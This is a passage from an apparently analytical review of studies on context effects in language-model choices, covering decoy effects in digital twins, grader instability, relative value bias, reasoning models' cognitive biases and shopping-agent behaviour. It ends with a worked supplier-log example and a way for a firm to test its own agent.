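*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 501 people with their "digital twins", language models prompted with a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions so as to imitate that person. Each person and their twin faced the same three hypothetical purchases: one with two options, one with an added decoy and one with an added option meant to create a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, with new descriptions that could not have been in the models' training data.

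The decoy made people significantly more likely to choose the target (p = 0.01). The twins' choices moved slightly in the other direction, but not significantly (p = 0.10). The compromise option had no significant effect on people overall (p = 0.38), though it did on those who took longer to decide. It made the twins significantly less likely to choose the target (p < 0.001).

The twins chose the target far more often than people did in all three kinds of purchase. This left less room for an increase, so we can't simply conclude that twins resist decoys. The reversed compromise effect also has an ordinary explanation. Unlike a decoy, the third option in a compromise test can be a reasonable purchase, so it can take buyers from both of the others. If 80% of buyers choose the target from two options and a third option then takes a tenth of each option's buyers, the target falls to 72%, but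 its odds against the original competitor stay at 4 to 1. Peng and colleagues analysed how often the target was chosen, not these odds, so their result does not establish that the twins broke independence.

Valkanova and Yordanov's results with recruiters conflict with Peng and colleagues' results with twins, but the experiments used different models, products and prompts. New descriptions may also change the results, because a model may have been trained on many accounts of the standard decoy experiments and repeat the expected answer when it recognises one.

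Some models now act as agents that read web pages and click on them. Kevin Bösch tested such agents in *Biased Decisions of Large Language Models* (2025). *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), which Bösch co-wrote, reports that the 2025 paper shows the decoy effect also occurs in these agents. If so, the effect does not require a tidy list of options in a text prompt.

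Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a formula with assumed biases stood in for the shopping agent. Decoys alone did essentially no harm to consumers, while a bias towards products in prominent positions reduced what consumers gained from their purchases by 29.4%. These results depend on the weights Affonso chose, so they show only that a decoy effect need not harm consumers much.

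### A third answer in front of a grader

The same problem can affect language models that rank other models' answers. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 graders rank three answers to a question, A, B and C, and then rank A, B and D, with A and B presented in the same order both times. They counted how often replacing C with D reversed a grader's preference between A and B.

| Grader | Replaced answer listed last | Replaced answer listed first |
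|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The larger model's choices were more stable, and both models' choices were less stable when the replaced answer came first in the list. This may be because the models process text in order, so an answer at the start can affect how they represent A and B, while one at the end can affect only the comparison that follows.

Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the graders reversed A and B when the third answer stayed the same. In a separate test with pairs, the same graders preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases, so their verdicts were inconsistent even when they saw only two answers. The reversal rates are therefore best read as upper limits on the effect of replacing the third answer.

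Bakshi and colleagues added near-copies to three-answer lists, using answers from closely related models. When they pooled four graders' choices over many prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. This shifted the log-odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split between the other two answers into about 52.5% to 47.5%. The shift was smaller when they compared choices within the same prompt, and it was clear for only two of the four graders.

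The gap between those results matters because pooling prompts can create a similarity effect by itself. Suppose model B is three times as strong as model A on coding prompts, and A is three times as strong as B on writing prompts. With equal numbers of each, they tie overall. Now add an exact copy of B and assume Luce's rule holds on every prompt. A's share becomes 1/7 on coding and 3/5 on writing, or 37% overall, while B's becomes 3/7 and 1/5, or 31%. B loses more of its overall share than A does, even though the odds between them stay the same on every prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to be strong on the same prompts, which is consistent with pooling explaining part of their overall result.

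## How far the findings carry to newer models and practical tasks

The models that took the transfer tests date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, became common. In the larger study, Hayes and colleagues ended every choice prompt with "Do not explain why", so the models had to name a machine without writing out any calculation. Reasoning models could in principle average each machine's payoffs, which is all the task requires. No published study appears to have given them the transfer test, so it is unknown whether they would still prefer the $18 machine to the $21 one.

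Newer bandit experiments do not fill this gap. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* tested more recent models but gave them only two options, so the options could not be re-paired. The other recent evidence concerns either the skills a transfer test requires or other biases.

### Choosing from a record of evidence

The closest evidence to a transfer test comes from an experiment by Ge and colleagues. They showed models payoff histories for two gambles, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to payoff-maximising choices. In one pair, the first gamble paid 5,000 with 80% probability and the second always paid 3,500, so a player who averages the payoffs should usually take the first.

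Most of the smaller, open reasoning models moved far from payoff-maximising choices when they were given histories instead of stated probabilities, although they generally stayed closer to those choices than conversational models did.

Ge and colleagues also varied whether the model had to explain itself. Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most models closer to payoff-maximising choices, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that improvement. The ban on explanations in the slot-machine tasks may therefore have made the models' choices worse. But Ge and colleagues' prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. The payoff-estimation prompt that nearly eliminated the bias in the first test required the model to give its estimates before choosing.

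Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated how players use evidence from how they search for it. In their game, each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. Each red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the one favouring red by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and each green result multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5).

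A player can fail by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Guiomar and colleagues measured the two failures separately:

sampling loss = (success of an ideal player) − (success with the model's presses and an ideal final choice)

inference loss = (success with the model's presses and an ideal final choice) − (the model's actual success)

Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average and sampling loss by only 3.0. The larger improvement was therefore in inference, the skill that the transfer test requires. The test involves no search because the record already contains every payoff.

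Fitted learning models suggest that reasoning helped by bringing the language models closer to giving early and late evidence equal weight and by making their final choices follow the evidence more closely. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then, from about the eleventh round, button A. The open model gpt-oss-20b stayed with C when it reasoned briefly and switched to A when it reasoned at length. Reasoning only partly reduced preferences for particular buttons. The game also had no fixed pairs of options, so it cannot show whether reasoning stops one option's results from affecting the value a model gives to the option beside it.

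### More reasoning does not remove every bias

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning reduces six other biases. They include anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and framing, in which describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice. Each of 30 business scenarios had two versions that differed only in a feature that should not matter. The models answered each version ten times on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options, and the bias score was:

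s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the irrelevant feature, and n is the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's. On the 11-option scale, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning ones. The cleanest comparisons were of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each tested with reasoning on and off. Across all the comparisons, the reasoning models' bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), or about a third of an option on the longer scale. So reasoning did not measurably reduce the biases, and the evidence that it increased them is weak.

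Most of the shifts went in the opposite direction from those in humans. Only anchoring clearly resembled the human bias, with an average score of +0.163. Framing averaged −0.336, and three other biases also leaned the opposite way in all seven models. Because each bias had only five scenarios, the reversal is firm only for framing.

None of the six biases tested was relative value bias, and the scenarios required judgements that arithmetic could not settle. The models also did not reason for long. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, whatever limit Kraishan requested. The results are a good reason not to assume that reasoning removes relative value bias, but they cannot be used to predict how a reasoning model would choose from a list of payoffs.

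The reversals suggest that any new transfer test should report errors on congruent and incongruent trials separately. A model could overcorrect and favour machines that had been worse than the alternatives shown with them. The existing bias measure could not distinguish this from random mistakes, but separate error rates would help to do so.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the original effect. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Restating numbers is a weaker step than estimating payoffs, because estimating gives the model the quantity it should compare.

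Longer reasoning seems to help more when an answer can be checked. *In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* (2026) reports that longer reasoning made models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 more rational, with diminishing returns, on benchmarks that included mathematics and programming. Averaging a list of payoffs is closer to those problems than to Kraishan's scenarios, so a reasoning model that recognises the slot-machine task as arithmetic will probably show less bias than GPT-4 did. This prediction is based on related tasks, but a transfer test could easily check it.

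### Does the bias grow with capability?

Hayes and colleagues suggested from GPT-4's results that relative value bias grows with a model's capacity "up to a point". Newer work has not tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Ge and colleagues found that larger models generally behaved more like a payoff-maximising player than smaller ones did, but they also behaved more like people.

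Sensitivity to another kind of context, the writing task, did appear to rise with capability. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare countries on a set of traits while working on different writing tasks. For each trait, they then tested whether a model's choices changed between each pair of tasks. The choices of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, changed significantly in 15 of 60 tests. The number was 20 to 22 for three mid-sized models and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable.

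This pattern has the same weakness as the comparison between GPT-4 and its rivals. Trhlik and colleagues' test used only choices that stayed the same when the two countries swapped places in the prompt. Noisier choices leave less usable data, so the test is less likely to detect a change even if the model is just as sensitive. The study also doesn't cover payoffs learned in pairs.

The bias may grow with a model's capability only up to a point. As models improve, they may at first identify which machine in each pair pays more and apply that ranking too widely, then stop relying on it once they can reliably average a long record of payoffs. GPT-5 nano chose almost perfectly between gambles, which shows that even a small recent model can maximise its payoff when the prompt states the amounts and the odds.

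*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supports the same distinction. The twelve models it tested chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. They reliably rejected an investment that was worse on both, even though they had to answer in a single token, with no room to reason. Adding such an investment as a third option could still change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two, but it changed the choice itself only when the model was close to indifferent between them.

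A model would probably choose the $21 machine just as easily if the prompt stated both machines' averages. Relative value bias appears when a model has to work out those averages from a record that also shows which machine won each round. A test that states the averages therefore cannot detect the bias, no matter how capable the model is.

### Shopping agents

In practical tasks, agents have to weigh several attributes at once. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues ran more than 80,000 trials in which agents built on 17 models shopped on a simulated website. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and was asked to add the better product to its cart. The two products came from the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. In further trials, the researchers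 made the ratings equal, and then the prices as well.

The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that an agent chose a product, in percentage points. A dagger marks a statistically significant effect.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Seen first | Seen first, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +61.8† | +24.5† | +75.5† | +16.7† | −5.1 |
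| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7† | +32.5† | +20.4 | −9.2 | −23.5† |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +48.8† | +33.8† | +75.1† | −2.0 | −47.4† |
| o4 Mini | +81.2† | +12.4 | +55.5† | +11.1 | −15.6† |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +88.8† | +92.7† |
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | not tested | +4.0 | not tested |

Most agents chose by rating, and by price when the ratings were equal. The direction of a difference seemed to matter more than its size. In a follow-up with six models, even doubling the price had only a modest effect. Cherep and colleagues conclude that small differences are enough to trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response.

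That resembles range normalisation within a pair. But the agent could see both products when it chose and had no history with either, so the experiment shows how agents compare options on a current list, not relative value bias.

Cherep and colleagues say the agents are much more biased than people, but part of that difference comes from how they collected the data. The human figures combine 30 people who made 50 choices each. If some shoppers care mainly about price and others prefer expensive brands, their preferences cancel out in the average, even if each person's preference is strong. A single model's 1,500 answers don't include these differences between people, so averaging them doesn't hide a strong preference in the same way.

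The agents also wrote out their reasoning before every action, but GPT-4.1 Nano still chose almost entirely by position. Written reasoning helps only if it addresses the relevant quantities.

Telling the agent what the user wanted had a much larger effect. When the prompt said the user did not trust expert recommendations, labels such as "Wirecutter's top pick" lost nearly all their influence. When it said the user valued them highly, the agents followed the label almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Stating one preference can therefore remove an unwanted influence, but it can also make the agent neglect other attributes.

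### When context should change a choice

A change in choice is an error only if the context that caused it is irrelevant to what the user wants. Much of what the shopping experiment measured is therefore not error. Ratings and prices are reasonable grounds for a purchase, and an agent without instructions has to give them some weight. It is sensible, for example, to strongly prefer the cheaper of two equally rated products.

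The order in which an agent opens two tabs has no bearing on which product is better. Choosing by position still does little harm when the products are equally good, because the agent has to break the tie somehow. GPT-4.1 Nano's position preference was clearly a fault because it also overrode differences in rating and price.

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) provides a clearer case of error. Models saw images unrelated to the payoffs, then chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. When the models separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good, the images had little effect and the estimates stayed close to the correct values. A model can thus have accurate information and not use it when choosing, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and its record of payoffs. The result also suggests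 that asking for an estimate in a separate query may not be enough, and that the estimate needs to be in the text from which the model makes its choice.

Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks fall between these cases. The five models they tested compared 15 countries on six traits, either while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Across all five, the choices changed significantly in 37% of the tests. The share was 40% for subjective traits, such as which country has "better vibes", and 31% for the two more objective traits, democracy and life expectancy.

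Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about life expectancy changed in six of ten comparisons between tasks, even though life expectancy does not depend on the format. For a question about vibes, a writer might reasonably pick a different country for a casual video than for a news article. The overall ranking was steadier than those counts suggest. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 positions on the objective traits, compared with 1.9 on the subjective ones.

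In the same study, models were asked to trade off outcomes such as lives in different regions. The implied exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model treated as equal to another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Values measured in one setting therefore may not hold in another. As with the countries, this result concerns the task in the current prompt, not payoffs learned in an earlier pairing.

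In the slot-machine tasks, the goal given in the prompt is the highest total payoff, and a machine's payoff does not depend on its neighbour's. Judging a machine by its neighbour's payoff is therefore an error. In practical work, it is often harder to tell whether a comparison is relevant.

### A log of suppliers

Suppose a firm has a northern and a southern warehouse, and an agent orders packaging for both. In the north, it splits each job between two suppliers, Ash and Birch. In the south, it splits each job between Cedar and Dale. Its log records how much each supplier saved against the budget:

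| Supplier | Warehouse | Average saving per job | Result in its pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | North | £340 | lower |
| Ash | North | £400 | higher |
| Cedar | South | £460 | lower |
| Dale | South | £520 | higher |

While the warehouses stay separate, an agent that follows relative value makes the right choice in each. Then the firm merges them, Dale has no spare capacity, and the agent must choose between Ash and Cedar. It picks Ash, because Ash usually beat Birch and Cedar usually lost to Dale. But Cedar saves £60 more per job, so the mistake costs the firm £12,000 over 200 jobs.

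In the learning model from the larger study, an agent would mistakenly prefer Ash to Cedar if ω, the weight on relative value, exceeded 0.25. This assumes a scale from £340 to £520, on which Ash has an absolute score of 0.33 and Cedar 0.67. The average ω was 0.109 with a neutral record, at which an agent would favour Cedar, and 0.257 with stated comparisons, at which it would be almost indifferent, with a slight lean towards Ash. These averages come from older models and other tasks, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast what a current agent would do.

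The form of the log determines what the agent has to work with:

| Form of the log | What the agent has when it compares Ash with Cedar |
|---|---|
| Both savings on one line: "Ash £410, Birch £335" | All the amounts, but it must collect and average them |
| The same line, plus "Ash saved £75 more" | All the amounts, plus repeated statements that favour Ash and count against Cedar |
| The winner only: "Ash beat Birch" | No amounts, so it cannot work out the right answer |
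| A summary for each supplier: "Ash: 40 jobs, average £400" | The two numbers it needs |

Stated comparisons suit a firm that will only choose within the original pairs. A log that names only the winner is the most dangerous form, and an agent could create one by accident. Agents that work for a long time may shorten their records to save space, and "prefer Ash in the north" is a natural summary of 40 jobs. In the slot-machine experiments, a better instruction could recover the right choice because every payoff stayed in the prompt. That would be impossible after such a summary, because the amounts would be gone.

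Ordinary software can produce the fourth form without a language model. The agent then only has to pick the larger of two numbers, much as the models did after estimating payoffs. Asking a separate question about each supplier made Jev's answers almost independent of the option list, but it would not be a substitute here because the log would still contain the old pairings.

Averages can also mislead if the jobs differ. Suppose southern jobs are simpler, and any supplier saves £100 more on them. Ash would then save £500 on a southern job, £40 more than Cedar, and would be the better choice. Ash's win over Birch does not establish this, since Birch may just be weaker than Dale. The log needs to record the type of job so that the agent can compare savings on similar work. Without that information, an outsider who sees the agent choose Ash cannot tell whether it adjusted sensibly or made a mistake.

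### How often the conditions arise

Hayes and colleagues are unsure how much harm the bias does in practice. They designed their tasks so that options that had been best in their original groups would often no longer be the best choice, and they withheld feedback in the transfer test so that the models could not correct themselves. They acknowledge that these artificial conditions "may not occur often in the real world". They still expect a model that learns from past outcomes in its prompt to favour options with higher relative value in real decisions.

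As the supplier example shows, the bias causes a mistake only when the agent learns about options in fixed groups and later chooses across them, and the better option lost in its old group. Even then, the mistake is expensive only if it lasts. If the firm tries Ash and Cedar side by side on a few jobs, the log will include jobs where Cedar saved more, and relative value will start to favour Cedar. If the agent instead gives Ash all the work, the log will contain no evidence that Cedar would have saved more.

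A firm could check its own agent by editing a copy of the log, keeping every supplier's savings the same but listing Ash beside Dale and Cedar beside Birch, so that Ash now loses its comparisons and Cedar wins. If the jobs are comparable, this change should not affect the choice between Ash and Cedar. Running both versions several times would show whether the agent chooses Ash more often with the original pairings than its normal variation would explain. Repeating the check on real logs from many firms would give an estimate of how often the bias changes actual decisions, which experiments with slot machines cannot provide.
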